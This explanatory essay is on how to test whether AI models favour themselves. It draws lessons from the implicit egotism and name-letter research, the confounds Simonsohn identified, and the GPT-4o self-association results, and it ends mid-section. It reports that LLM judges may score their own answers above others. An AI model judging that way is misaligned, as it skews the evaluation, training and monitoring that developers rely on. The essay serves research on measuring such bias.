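# Testing whether an AI system favours itself: confounds, controls and the lesson of implicit egotism

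## What it means to say that a person or a model favours itself

Psychologists have claimed that people are drawn to things that resemble them, and computer scientists now make a similar claim about language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Pelham, Mirenberg and Jones (2002), in *Why Susie sells seashells by the seashore*, reported that more dentists are named Dennis or Denise than the popularity of those names would predict. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and had it write either its own name or a rival's beside each. An indifferent model would put its own name with the good words and the rival's with the bad ones 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so about 90 percent of the time when the rival was Claude, and 98 percent when it was Gemini.

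Both claims infer a cause from a count, and the count is often better supported than the cause. In *Spurious?*, Simonsohn (2011) re-examined the name studies and found the same surplus of matches, but traced most of it to age, ethnicity, geography and cases where the choice had influenced the name. Whether the findings on language models hold up better depends on how well researchers rule out equivalent explanations.

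### From liking a letter to choosing a life

The dentist claim grew out of a much smaller laboratory finding. Nuttin (1985), in *Narcissism beyond Gestalt and awareness*, showed that people like the letters of their own name better than other letters, which is now called the name-letter effect. According to Hoorens (2015), in *What's Really in a Name-Letter Effect?*, Nuttin got the idea on a highway, when he noticed that the licence plates that gave him a pleasant feeling contained letters from his name.

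People like common letters better than rare ones, and common letters are also more likely to appear in anyone's name, so a girl called Anna may like the letter A simply because everybody does. Nuttin controlled for this with a paired design. He gave schoolgirls pairs of letters, one from the girl's own name and one from outside it, and asked which was more attractive. Each girl also judged the pairs made from a partner's name, and the partner judged hers. Both girls saw the same pairs, so the letters' shape, sound and frequency could not explain a difference between their choices. The girls still tended to prefer the letters from their own names, although they did not know that the lists had anything to do with names. Nuttin concluded that "mere belongingness to self" was enough to make a letter more attractive.

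Two girls' names often share several letters, which shrinks the difference the test can detect, so Nuttin matched girls whose names had no syllable in common. The effect is modest in any case. In his 1987 follow-up, 2,047 students across twelve languages each marked their six favourite letters. On average, a letter had a 0.30 chance of being marked if it was in the student's name and a 0.20 chance if it was not.

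Later work has supported the finding, and Hoorens reviews replications in the Roman, Greek, Cyrillic, Thai and Japanese hiragana scripts. The effect grows over the primary school years and also appears in alphabets that people learn later. Both results are evidence against the explanation that people like the letters of their name because those are usually the first they learned to write, since that preference should fade during primary school. Bulgarian and Thai participants showed the effect in the Roman alphabet, but Polish participants did not show it in Cyrillic, at a time when they had to learn Russian and were not keen to. People also overestimate how often their own letters occur in everyday language, but those who particularly like their name show a stronger letter preference without any greater overestimate. This is evidence against the explanation that people prefer their own letters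 because they think those letters are more common than they are.

Implicit egotism is the hypothesis that this liking extends beyond the laboratory, so that people are unconsciously drawn to things that resemble themselves, including places, jobs and partners. Pelham, Carvallo and Jones reason in *Implicit Egotism* that if Dennis loves the letter D, he might also be drawn to Denver, dentistry and a woman called Denise.

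It is a long step from preferring a letter to choosing a career because of it. Circling a letter on paper takes almost no effort, whereas a career in dentistry takes years and depends on money, schooling and family, which could easily outweigh a slight preference for a letter. The evidence is also harder to interpret. Nuttin paired each girl with someone who judged the same letters but did not have them in their own name. A researcher with a directory of dentists has no such comparison and must calculate how many Dennises to expect if names had no effect. Parents also do not choose names at random. Pelham and colleagues acknowledged that archival studies, however ingenious, cannot match randomization, and ran some experiments for that reason. One can accept the name-letter effect and still doubt that it shapes life choices. Simonsohn calls the laboratory evidence "abundant and convincing"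 in the same article that disputes the field studies.

### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The same probabilities also show how likely an existing text is under the model. Multiplying the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole sequence, as explained in Vassar's lecture slides *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025).

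Long texts always come out as improbable on this measure, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means that a text is predictable to the model, and in that sense familiar, even if the model has never processed that exact text. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model builds it largely from tokens to which it gives high probability. In the experiments of *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026),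 models' own outputs were rarely among the texts with the highest perplexity. Research on models therefore faces the same problem that Nuttin faced with letter frequency, which is that the things that belong to the self are also familiar.

A person normally knows their own name, but whether a language model does depends partly on how one reaches it. Most people use a chat website or an app, where the company places a system prompt, a block of instructions and background information, before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that Claude's website and apps use one at the start of every conversation, and that Anthropic's updates to it do not apply to the API (application programming interface), through which a developer's own software sends text to the model. Most research uses the API, where the developer writes the system prompt or leaves it out. In a sample request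 from OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, the developer's prompt describes the model as an assistant that translates corporate jargon into plain English.

The website's prompt may also supply the model's name. When asked, GPT-4o disclosed a system prompt that began by telling it that it was ChatGPT. Without such a line, a model can misidentify itself. When Lehr and colleagues asked models which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0, though the question was leading. A name that a prompt gives to a model, true or false, is an assigned identity. Experimenters can change it at will, unlike a person's name.

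Much of the research concerns judges, which are language models used to score an answer or choose between answers. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes both tasks and lists known faults, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the list. A careful tester therefore shows each pair of answers in both orders.

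In the two-answer version, the judge receives a question and answers A and B, and must reply with one letter. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, read the judge's preference from its next-token probabilities. If the judge gives probability 0.7 to a vote for A, its preference score for A on that question is 0.7. The judge's self-preference score is the average of these scores over many questions where A is its own answer. A judge with a high score could do harm beyond model rankings, because developers also use judges to train and monitor other models.

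### A measurement and an explanation

Self-preference is a measured result in which a model scores or chooses something tied to itself above an alternative, whatever the cause. Self-regard is one explanation of that result, in which the model favours the thing because it represents the thing as itself or its own.

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average preference score of 0.7 against those of a weaker model. This is self-preference, but it may also be accurate judging if the judge's answers were better on most of the questions. We can't tell from the score alone whether the judge was fair or biased, and a larger sample of the same kind would only make the score more precise.

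Papers use these words differently. Lehr and colleagues use "self-preference" for specific empirical outcomes and "self-love" for the wider family of self-enhancing effects. Roytburg and colleagues define self-preference bias more strictly, counting only the extra probability that a judge gives to its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. Their title mentions narcissism, which is a possible explanation for the behaviour rather than a name for the behaviour itself. Readers who see "self-preference" should check what the experiment measured before concluding anything about the model's attitude to itself.

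### Expected matches, confounds and reversed causes

A surplus of matches has to be measured against a baseline. Simonsohn summarises each name study with the actual-to-expected ratio (R), which is the observed frequency of a match divided by the frequency expected without any preference. An R of 1 means no effect.

In an invented town of 10,000 workers, 250 are called Flora and 400 are florists. If names and jobs were unrelated, 2.5 percent of the florists, or 10, would be called Flora. There are actually 13, so R is 13/10, or 1.3, and Floras appear to favour floristry. With counts this small, chance could easily account for the extra three, but suppose that a hundred such towns show the same pattern. We can then split the workers by age.

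| Workers | Total | Named Flora | Florists | Expected Flora florists | Observed | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 10,000 | 250 | 400 | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Older half | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Younger half | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Within each half, Floras are just as likely as anyone else to sell flowers. Flora was a fashionable name when the older workers were born, and floristry is an older person's trade in this town, so the name and the trade are associated in the total. Age here is a confound, a third factor that produces the observed link without the proposed cause. The 1.3 was calculated correctly, but from an expected number that did not account for age.

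Now suppose that age played no part, and that three of the 13 Floras were given other names at birth and took the name Flora after opening a shop, because it looked good on the sign. For those three, the job led to the name, which is reverse causation. The other ten are about as many as chance predicts.

Both problems can arise with language models. Answer quality can be a confound, since a capable model tends to write good answers and a competent judge tends to prefer them. Reverse causation is easier to miss. Lehr and colleagues point out that a model may treat a certain style as good and therefore write in it, much as a person might imitate an admired author. Such a model would rate its own text highly because it already preferred the style, not because the text was its own.

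The largest possible R depends on the expected rate. In the word-association test the expected rate was one half, so GPT-4o's results of 0.901 and 0.984 give ratios of about 1.8 and 1.97. Even a model that matched every word would have had a ratio of only 2. Where the expected rate is a fraction of a percent, as with most pairs of names, R can reach the hundreds. An R of 1.9 can therefore be close to the maximum in one study and unremarkable in another, so differences in R between studies don't measure differences in strength of feeling.

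None of the definitions involves feeling. Self-preference is a number. Self-regard also requires that something inside the model marks a thing as the model's own and that this mark shifts the output, but the mark need not come with any experience. A backup program can treat its own log files differently from those of other programs, and nobody would conclude that it has feelings about them. Lehr and colleagues write of self-love but state that their results "do not imply sentience, agency or free will". The human hypothesis does not depend on conscious self-admiration either, since implicit egotism is by definition unconscious. Evidence for self-regard would be a verdict that changes when ownership changes and everything else stays the same. Nuttin obtained this comparison by giving two girls the same letters.

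## How the name studies were explained by age, ethnicity, place and reversed causes

Between 2002 and 2004, Brett Pelham, John Jones and their colleagues published three articles containing sixteen field studies of names and life choices. The first, *Why Susie sells seashells by the seashore*, covered where people live and what jobs they do. *Assessing the Validity of Implicit Egotism* (Pelham, Carvallo and colleagues, 2003) added towns and streets, and *How do I love thee?* (Jones, Pelham and two co-authors, 2004) covered marriage.

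Simonsohn rejects the argument that the number of studies counts in the hypothesis's favour. That argument relies on one idea explaining all sixteen studies, while a sceptic needs a different explanation for each. He writes that the number is a by-product of how the researchers chose to investigate. Many weak tests do not combine into a strong one if the flaw in each biases the result in the same direction.

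Simonsohn grouped the results into eight findings and ran fourteen new studies on them. He usually reproduced the surplus of matches first, then looked for a comparison in which a suspected hidden cause could not operate, and checked whether the surplus remained. Gallucci (2003) had already argued, in *I sell seashell by the seashore and my name is Jack*, that the hypothesis failed for most of the names. Simonsohn disputes only the cause of the surplus.

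### Age: the dentists named Dennis

The claim about Dennis compares the name with Jerry and Walter, which were about as common. In the 1990 US census, 0.415 percent of people were named Dennis, and Jerry and Walter averaged 0.416 percent. *Dennis the Denver dentist and Laura the Louisiana lawyer* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Statistical Modeling, quotes a passage reporting that a nationwide search found 482 dentists named Dennis, 270 named Jerry and 257 named Walter. If names made no difference, each name should have had about a third of the 1,009 dentists, or 336. Dennis had 48 percent of them, which gives R = 482/336 = 1.43.

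The expected number, 336, is an average that includes the Dennises. The ratio would be 1.83 if the expected number were the average of the other two names, 263.5. Both ratios describe the same 1,009 dentists, so anyone comparing ratios between studies has to check how each expected number was calculated.

The larger problem is that the census counts everybody, including children and the retired, whereas a directory of dentists lists mostly people of working age. Walter is an older name than Dennis, so more Walters had retired from dentistry, and from every other job, by the time of the search. According to Andrew Gelman's blog (2009), the name Dennis peaked in the 1940s and 1950s, which would put many Dennises in mid-career around 2000.

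Simonsohn had no birth dates for the dentists, so he tested the age explanation using another occupation. If the surplus comes from the ages of people called Dennis, it should also appear in occupations that sound nothing like the name. He searched a directory of lawyers for the same three names and got R = 1.38, compared with 1.43 for dentists. The difference could be chance, since a gap at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference (p = .25). For Denise, compared with Beverly and Tammy, the ratio among lawyers was 1.72.

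The lawyers are a placebo outcome, one that the hidden cause should affect and the proposed cause should not. A commenter called Donovan had already run a similar check, reported in *Names and life choices* (2009) on Andrew Gelman's blog. He compared dentists with all providers in a federal registry of everyone who bills for health care in the United States.

| Group | Dennis | Jerry | Walter | Dennis's share | R |
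|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists, original search | 482 | 270 | 257 | 47.8% | 1.43 |
| Lawyers, Simonsohn | 2,889 | 1,411 | 2,000 | 45.9% | 1.38 |
| Dentists, federal registry | 556 | 291 | 310 | 48.1% | 1.44 |
| All health-care providers, federal registry | 4,442 | 2,423 | 2,502 | 47.4% | 1.42 |

Pelham replied to Donovan that "doctor" also starts with D, so the letter might have drawn Dennises into medicine generally. Donovan pointed out that the registry also covers psychologists, optometrists and chiropractors. Pelham's objection doesn't apply to the lawyers, but it is sound in principle, because the comparison will hide a real effect if the proposed cause also affects the placebo outcome.

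Age is probably not the whole explanation. The directory had more lawyers called Walter than Jerry, even though Walter is the older name and retirement alone would have left fewer. Simonsohn allows for "some other unobserved" difference between the names and suspects that social class plays a part. The placebo outcome also controls for class, as long as class affects the two professions in much the same way.

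Simonsohn's next case was the original study's finding of 93 published geoscientists named George or Geoffrey, where eight comparison names predicted 65.5 (R = 1.42). He counted doctoral and other dissertations written since 1950. Georges and Geoffreys had written 682 in the geosciences against an expected 550.2 (R = 1.24), but they had also written 25,351 in all the other sciences against an expected 19,250.6 (R = 1.32). Among scientists, Georges and Geoffreys were if anything slightly less likely than others to choose the geosciences (R = 0.94, p = .07). Simonsohn does not establish why so many scientists have these names. Perhaps the families who chose them were more likely to send their sons to graduate school. The comparison with other sciences is valid whatever the reason, because it removes any influence that raises both counts equally.

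One of the dentist results was not retested in this way. It came from a comparison of eight names beginning with Den and eight beginning with La among dentists and lawyers in the most populous states. Among women, there were 30 dentists with Den names where 21.4 were expected, a surplus of fewer than nine. For men the figures were 247 and 229.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Simonsohn showed that age could produce such a pattern. The United States had three lawyers per dentist in 1970 and six in 2000, which made law the younger profession. Den names had become less common relative to La names over recent decades, so lawyers would have fewer of them anyway. However, the directories gave no birth dates, and Simonsohn said he couldn't tell how much of the result age explained.

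Even the uncorrected figures imply that the name had a small effect on people called Dennis. According to the 2005 post, there were 221 "extra" Dennis dentists and about 620,000 Dennises in the labour force, so 0.035 percent of Dennises would have become dentists because of their name. When an outcome is this rare, a slight mismatch in age or background between two groups of names is enough to produce a high R.

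### Age again: Eric and Erica

In the marriage research, Jones, Pelham and their colleagues took twelve pairs of similar first names, such as Eric and Erica, and counted joint listings in a national phone directory. Because names go in and out of fashion and people tend to marry within their generation, they sorted the pairs into three groups by the popularity of the man's name in the 1920 and 1960 censuses, and compared names only within a group. Eric's group also included Patrick, Michael and Christopher. Ten of the twelve pairs had more joint listings than expected, and the average R was 1.08.

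Three groups control only crudely for the popularity of names, which changes every year. Simonsohn found that the popularity of the two names had risen and fallen together in ten of the twelve pairs, with a correlation above .9 in five of them. Eric and Erica, for example, were popular at the same time. Twenty or thirty years later, an Eric looking for a wife his own age would meet more Ericas than a Patrick would, even if he had no preference for the name.

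Phone listings have a second problem, since two people who share a telephone may be a father and daughter rather than a married couple. Parents often give children names like their own. In birth records for the same twelve pairs, Simonsohn found matches between parent and child at 1.93 times the expected rate.

The test had to compare Erics with men who would marry Ericas exactly as often if the resemblance between the names had no effect. To find them, Simonsohn took 7.58 million Texas marriages from 1966 to 2007 and built a table with 2,226 men's names as columns and 2,967 women's names as rows. Each cell held the number of marriages between men and women with those names. If two columns are highly correlated, men with those two names marry women of each name in nearly the same proportions. They are therefore likely to be similar in age, ethnicity and region, although nobody has measured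 these.

He also chose the controls so that a real preference for one's own letters would not appear in them too and cancel out in the comparison. When he looked for men who resembled the Andrews, for example, he left marriages to women with A names out of the correlation and excluded control names beginning with A. He then kept the three best matches for each man's and each woman's name. Eric's were Christopher, Jonathan and Aaron, and Erica's were Jessica, Monica and Vanessa.

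The raw counts in Simonsohn's appendix show how much these matched names change the result. Each row of the table includes only couples in which both people have a name from the group being compared, so the totals differ.

| Data and comparison names | Erics paired with an Erica | Comparison men paired with an Erica | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone listings, original names | 57 of 1,319 (4.3%) | 207 of 10,066 (2.1%) | 1.9 |
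| Texas marriages, original names | 52 of 548 (9.5%) | 335 of 6,937 (4.8%) | 1.8 |
| Texas marriages, matched names | 52 of 353 (14.7%) | 206 of 1,437 (14.3%) | 1.02 |

Switching from phone listings to marriages barely changes Eric's ratio, but using better comparison names then removes nearly all of the surplus. The average R across all twelve pairs fell from 1.08 in the phone listings to 1.03 in the marriages and 1.00 with matched names, and no single pair remained significantly above 1. Pelham objected on Andrew Gelman's blog (2011) that several of Simonsohn's key tests were biased against the hypothesis, but granted that Simonsohn had raised the standard for ruling out confounds.

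Using matched names requires a lot of data. Choosing the controls took data on millions of marriages, and only 353 Erics remained in the final comparison. The advantage is that the researcher does not have to guess in advance which background differences matter.

### Place: Georgias in Georgia

The first study in the 2002 article looked at women called Florence, Georgia, Louise and Virginia. Using US Social Security death records, Pelham and colleagues reported that these women had lived in the state resembling their name 44 percent more often than chance predicted. An obvious explanation is that parents in Virginia like to call their daughters Virginia.

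The researchers anticipated this objection. The records give both the state where a person applied for a Social Security number and the state where they last received benefits. People whose two states differed must have moved, so the researchers repeated the analysis on them alone. The National Humanities Center's *Do You Know What You're Doing?* (2009) reports that women were still about 18 percent more likely than chance to have moved to a state that resembled their name, and 36 percent more likely for the exact matches, Virginia and Georgia.

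Simonsohn calls this control clever but shows two ways it can fail. First, Americans used to get their Social Security numbers years after birth, when some had already left the state where they were born, and people who have left their birth state are unusually likely to go back. A woman born in Georgia and named after it, who got her number in Ohio and later returned, would appear in the data as an Ohioan who had chosen to move to Georgia. Second, names that are popular in one state tend to be popular in nearby states, and people move to nearby states more than to distant ones. In 1986, George was a leading baby name in Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas, but it was outside the top 100 in every state of the Northwest and the Mountain West.

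Simonsohn therefore tested whether people stay in states that resemble their names. If a George likes Georgia because of its name, he should be less likely than his neighbours to leave. Simonsohn used the records of the 5.97 million people born after 1935, since they had probably received their numbers closer to birth. Across the eight men's and women's names in the original studies, people had obtained their number in the matching state 1.27 times as often as expected, which supports the baby-name explanation. But they were no more likely to stay there (R = 0.99). In Georgia, 1,091 of 1,469 Georges stayed, or 74 percent, compared with 78 percent of everyone else.

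About three-quarters of people stay anyway, so R could not have gone much above 1.3 here. But the test covers 3,945 people with matching names, enough to detect a shift of more than a few percent.

The pattern was the same for surnames. People whose surname begins with Cal made up a larger share of those who got their number in California than of the rest of the country, but they then stayed at almost the same rate as other Californians (76.8 percent against 76.6). Across all the surnames, R was 1.06 for starting in the matching state and 1.00 for staying. A further doubt is that the original surname study relied on an online phone book. When Simonsohn searched three such directories for people with the surname California, the first result in each was a business, including "Locksmith California".

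Names seemed to attract newcomers to a state but not to keep people already there. Simonsohn suspected that the attraction was not real, and tested this by using states with dissimilar names as placebos. For every state, he calculated the percentage of natives and the percentage of arrivals who had a given name. The correlation between the two averaged .87 over the eight names, ranging from .57 for Louis to .96 for Virgil. States with many native Georges receive many Georges from elsewhere, even when the state's name does not resemble theirs. If resemblance added anything, Georgia should have had a larger share of Georges among its arrivals than its share among natives would predict. It did not, since about 0.83 percent of natives and 0.82 percent of arrivals were named George. Virginias in Virginia were also close to the general trend.

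Simonsohn's fourteen studies do not cover everything in the 2002 article. One of the results he did not examine concerns cities named after saints, where 445 women shared their city's name, compared with an expected 308.8, and 3,956 men did, compared with an expected 3,476. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that a city with a saint's name probably has a strongly Christian culture, in which all saints' names are popular, and proposed counting the Peters in St. Paul. That count would be another placebo outcome, because if Peters are as overrepresented there as Pauls are, religion is a better explanation than egotism.

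### Ethnicity: four surnames in Texas

The marriage research also reported that brides and grooms share a surname initial more often than expected by chance. If 5 percent of grooms and 4 percent of brides have a surname starting with A, then 0.2 percent of marriages should join two A surnames, and adding the figures for every letter gives the total expected rate. In Walker County, Georgia, the expected rate was 6.67 percent and the actual rate was 7.65 percent, a ratio (R) of 1.15. In Liberty County, Florida, R was 1.26.

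The multiplication assumes that anyone might marry anyone, but people tend to marry within their own ethnic group, and ethnic groups have different surnames. The original researchers replied that the counties they studied were very white, up to 95 percent. Simonsohn used all 195,030 marriages that took place in Texas in 2001 to find out how much ethnic mixture it takes to create a false surplus.

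Chance predicted 251 marriages between partners who already shared a surname, but there were 1,484. Four surnames stood out, all of them Asian: Patel, Nguyen, Kim and Tran. Of the grooms called Patel, 63 percent married a bride called Patel, more than 2,000 times the expected rate. The four names together supplied 217 of the same-surname marriages, which were 0.11 percent of all marriages in Texas that year but 17.6 percent of the surplus. If everyone else in the state had matched at the rate chance predicts, the total would have been 251 + 217 = 468, and R would have been 1.86. That small group alone would have made the whole population appear to prefer partners with their own surname.

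A referee pointed out that the figures would look the same if Vietnamese or Indian Americans were extraordinarily egotistical. Simonsohn checked this by keeping only marriages in which both partners had one of the twelve most common Vietnamese surnames. The ratio for sharing a surname had been 444 for Nguyen in the whole state, but it was 1.06 among these 651 couples, which is compatible with no effect.

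A researcher can control for a suspected confound by repeating the test in a homogeneous sample, where people are alike in that respect and so it can't explain the result. Simonsohn tested for shared initials among 24,645 Texas couples in which both partners had one of 200 strongly Hispanic surnames. The partners still shared an initial more often than expected (R = 1.14). The original authors had found the same pattern in their own Hispanic sample and had taken it as evidence against the ethnic explanation.

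But two people with the same surname necessarily share an initial. When Simonsohn excluded those couples, 1,819 Hispanic couples shared an initial, compared with an expected 1,819.3. The same step reduced R from 1.15 to 1.03 in Walker County and from 1.26 to 1.16 in Liberty County. Liberty was about half black in 1900, interracial marriage was illegal in Florida until 1967, and black and white residents had different distributions of initials, so ethnicity is a likely source of the remainder there. After accounting for shared surnames and ethnicity, there was no sign of an attraction between initials. But even among Hispanic couples, identical surnames were 1.77 times as common as expected.

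### Reversed causes: brides, towns and streets

A preference for one's own name should extend to nearly identical names, because laboratory studies of implicit egotism report effects from much weaker resemblances. In one experiment in *How do I love thee?*, men who had just written about their own flaws were more attracted to a woman whose screen name contained the first three letters of their surname. So a man called Gonzalez who is drawn to women called Gonzalez should also be drawn, perhaps a little less, to women called Gonzales.

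Simonsohn tested this on ten pairs of similar Hispanic surnames, using 13,335 Texas marriages in which both partners had one of the twenty names. Among grooms called Gonzalez, 32.1 percent married a Gonzalez, compared with 19.3 percent of the other grooms. But only 10.6 percent married a Gonzales, compared with 10.8 percent of the other grooms. All twenty surnames had more exact matches than expected, with an overall R of 1.9, while the overall R for near matches was 0.97.

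This near-match test separates the effect of liking a name from an administrative or family cause. The effect of liking should fade gradually as the resemblance weakens, whereas a clerical cause or a relative's surname produces only exact matches. Pelham suggested in an interview that people may be repelled by a near copy of their own name. But Mora and Morales are hardly near copies, and the repulsion would have to cancel the attraction almost exactly in many pairs of names.

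More likely, some brides had taken the groom's surname before the recorded wedding. A couple may have married earlier in church or abroad and then registered the marriage in Texas. A widow may have married a relative of her late husband. Most of these histories can't be traced in a marriage index, but Simonsohn was able to look for couples who had married, divorced and then married each other again, by which time the bride had had her husband's surname for years. Of the 1,484 same-surname couples in 2001, he found at least 68 who appeared to have done this.

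Sixty-eight couples are under 5 percent of the total, so remarriage on its own accounts for little of the surplus. The true number is surely higher, though nobody knows by how much, because Simonsohn could trace only couples with unusual names whose earlier marriage and divorce were both in the database he searched. The remarriages show that the marriage sometimes explains the name. The missing preference for near matches is a stronger reason to think that such cases make up most of the surplus.

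Reversed causes are easier to see in towns. For the thirty most common American surnames, the 2003 article compared each name's share of the national population with its share in towns whose names contained it, such as Smiths in Smithville. Twenty-seven of the names were more common in the matching towns, with an overall R of 1.41. Simonsohn had a research assistant look for the founders of 143 towns with the highest proportions of matching residents. The assistant identified the founders of 95, and in 72 percent of those towns the founder had the surname in question. If a Miller founded Millersburg and some of the family stayed, the town would have a high proportion of Millers.

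These were the towns with the most matches, so the 72 percent is not an estimate for towns in general. Simonsohn did not recalculate R without them. He offers the founders as a plausible explanation of the surplus, and it is a good one, but the evidence differs in kind from that in the marriage and state studies, where the analysis showed the surplus disappearing.

He did run a new test for streets. The 2003 article had reported that people live disproportionately on streets that share their surname. But residents sometimes name a street after themselves, especially in the country. In Lodi, New York, many stretches of road are named after the original landowner. To reduce this problem, the article had added a second set of surnames: Hill, Park, Lane, Street, Washington and Jefferson. R fell from 1.59 for common surnames such as Smith and Johnson to 1.07 for the second set. Ethnicity might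 well explain some of the remaining effect. The study had compared Park and Hill directly, and about 66 percent of Americans with the surname Park are Asian, compared with less than 1 percent of those named Hill.

Simonsohn reproduced the surplus in the voter register for New York State (R = 1.32). He then looked for resemblances that could not have arisen because a resident named the street. He tested whether men called William were more likely to live on a Williams Street, and whether people with surnames like Westfield were more likely to have addresses containing "West", which depends on the direction of the road. The overall R was 0.92, significantly below 1.

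A result below 1 doesn't support the hypothesis, but if there were no effect, we would expect a result closer to 1. Most of the shortfall comes from the surnames beginning with West. Of the people with these surnames, 266 lived at a "West" address, while the counts in Simonsohn's appendix imply about 327 by chance. The most likely reason is that these families and the streets are both spread unevenly over the state. If so, geography still affects this comparison, and the 0.92 should not count as evidence that people avoid their own names.

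### A result that did not repeat: birthdays

One of the eight findings had no obvious confound. The 2002 article tested whether people born on dates such as February 2 or March 3 were disproportionately likely to live in towns with the same number in their names, such as Two Harbors for February 2. Of 485 people, 94 lived in a matching town, compared with an expected total of about 70 (R = 1.33, p < .001). Parents cannot easily time a birth to match a town's name, and no ethnic group's birthdays are concentrated on these dates.

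Simonsohn doubted the result because the laboratory effect behind it is weak. The first study to show that people like their birthday numbers found a much smaller, non-significant effect for numbers below twelve, the only numbers the town study used. When a result has no plausible confound, it may still be due to chance, and the natural control is to repeat the test on more people.

He did so four times. First, he kept the towns but counted everyone whose day of birth matched, whatever the month, because the laboratory studies had treated the day and the month separately. He found 967 matches and expected 954.5 (R = 1.01). The other three tests used the New York voters and asked whether people born on April 4 are more likely to live at number 4, in apartment 4 or on 4th Street. An effect should be easier to find here, because every address has a number, whereas few towns do, and moving to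 a different apartment takes less effort than moving to a different town. The ratios were 0.98 for house numbers and 1.01 for both apartments and streets. The house-number test alone had 1,827 matching people, about twenty times as many as the original study. None of the 21 tests on individual dates reached the usual 5 percent level of significance.

None of the four exactly repeats the original, so they can't prove that the 94 people in matching towns were a fluke. Simonsohn concludes only that there is "more than reasonable doubt" about the finding.

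## What survived the reanalysis

Simonsohn's fourteen studies undercut the evidence that people's names influence whom they marry, what job they do and which state they live in. At the end of the article, he nevertheless wrote, "I personally do believe in the psychological reality of implicit egotism," and added that it might influence some real decisions. Researchers then argued about which decisions it influences and what kind of evidence could show this.

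### The 2011 exchange

Brett Pelham and Mauricio Carvallo wrote a short rebuttal, which Pelham summarised on Andrew Gelman's blog. He thought Simonsohn's tests were biased against the hypothesis and less powerful than they looked, and that averaging across all the names had hidden an effect. If people are drawn to names like their own, the attraction should be strongest where the names are almost identical, as with Eric and Erica or Carl and Carla. Pelham said that for such pairs, taken together, the Texas data showed clearly more marriages than expected, even with Simonsohn's strict comparison names.

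The complaint about power is fair for single pairs. With only 353 Erics in the matched comparison, chance alone could move the ratio by about a quarter in either direction. The pooled result for all twelve pairs is far more precise, at R = 1.01 (p = .36). Pelham's point about close resemblance is also a reasonable prediction from the theory. But all twelve pairs shared at least four letters, so the cutoff for strong resemblance is a matter of choice, and someone who chooses it after seeing the results can usually find a group of names with a ratio above 1. Eric and Erica, one of Pelham's own examples, had a matched ratio of 1.02. Any remaining effect in these pairs is much smaller than the surplus the original research reported.

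Simonsohn wrote *In Defense of Diligence* (2011) in reply, arguing that evidence, logic or both contradicted the rebuttal's specific objections. He also accused Pelham and his colleagues of almost never including controls and of sometimes misreporting facts in ways that made the confounds look less important. In an example from his first article, their marriage research had described Smith, Johnson, Williams, Jones and Brown as "extremely common Caucasian names", and they had argued from this that ethnicity could not explain why people with these surnames married each other. In the 2000 census, only 61.7 percent of people with these surnames were white.

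The rejoinder ended with suggestions for future research, including what Simonsohn called an easy, catch-all way to account for confounds. Comparison names of the kind he had used for the Texas marriages soon helped to resolve a related dispute, about the effects of a name's meaning rather than people's liking for things that resemble them. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser ("emperor"), were more likely to be managers. They then wrote *Matched-names analysis reveals no evidence of name-meaning effects* with Simonsohn, their critic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Surnames Not Linked to Career Status After All*, 12 percent of the Kaisers in the new analysis were managers, compared with 13 percent of people with equally common surnames. The comparison exposed an error in the original database,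 which had overestimated the share of people with rarer surnames.

Pelham also argued that researchers should deal with confounds by running experiments rather than designing ever more complex field studies. Random assignment does remove those confounds, so the experiments are good evidence that the effect exists, but they can't show how much it affects career choice. Pelham complained that Simonsohn had not explained why an effect he accepted in the laboratory should disappear outside it, but Simonsohn's article did offer an explanation.

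### Why a small taste needs a close choice

Simonsohn points out that psychological quirks other than implicit egotism demonstrably affect large decisions, not only trivial ones. Whether people join a retirement savings programme, for example, depends partly on which option is the default. He suggests that implicit egotism may be weaker than the effect of a default. He also distinguishes the importance of a decision from how much better the best option is than the second best. Buying a house is a major decision, but a buyer may be almost indifferent about whether an extra bedroom is worth another $50,000, and then a slight preference can decide the choice.

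The same liking for a shared initial can produce different values of R, depending on how close the choices were to begin with. As an invented example, suppose that people score two options out of 100 and choose the higher, and that sharing an initial with an option adds one point to its score. If the original gaps are spread evenly from 50 points in favour of the matching option to 50 points against it, the extra point changes one decision in a hundred. The share of people choosing the matching option then rises from 50 to 51 percent, giving an R of 1.02. If the gaps are spread evenly from 2 points in favour to 2 against, the extra point changes one decision in four, and the share rises from 50 to 75 percent, giving an R of 1.5.

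Simonsohn argues that few people are nearly indifferent between their spouse and the next best candidate, or between Georgia and another state. So there may be too few Georges who are undecided about Georgia for a study to detect the effect of the name. Careful thought may also weaken the effect. In *The judicial superego* (2024), Chen cites experiments in which thinking about reasons inhibited people's preference for the letters in their own names.

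This account is plausible, but it could excuse any failure to find an effect, because a defender can always say the choice was not close enough. Researchers can test it only if they identify close choices in advance and look for the effect there.

### Hurricanes

In the field study that Simonsohn found most convincing, Chandler, Griffin and Sorensen (2008) examined Red Cross donations to test whether people give more readily after a hurricane that shares their initial. Many donors probably have no strong view about which disaster's victims should receive their money.

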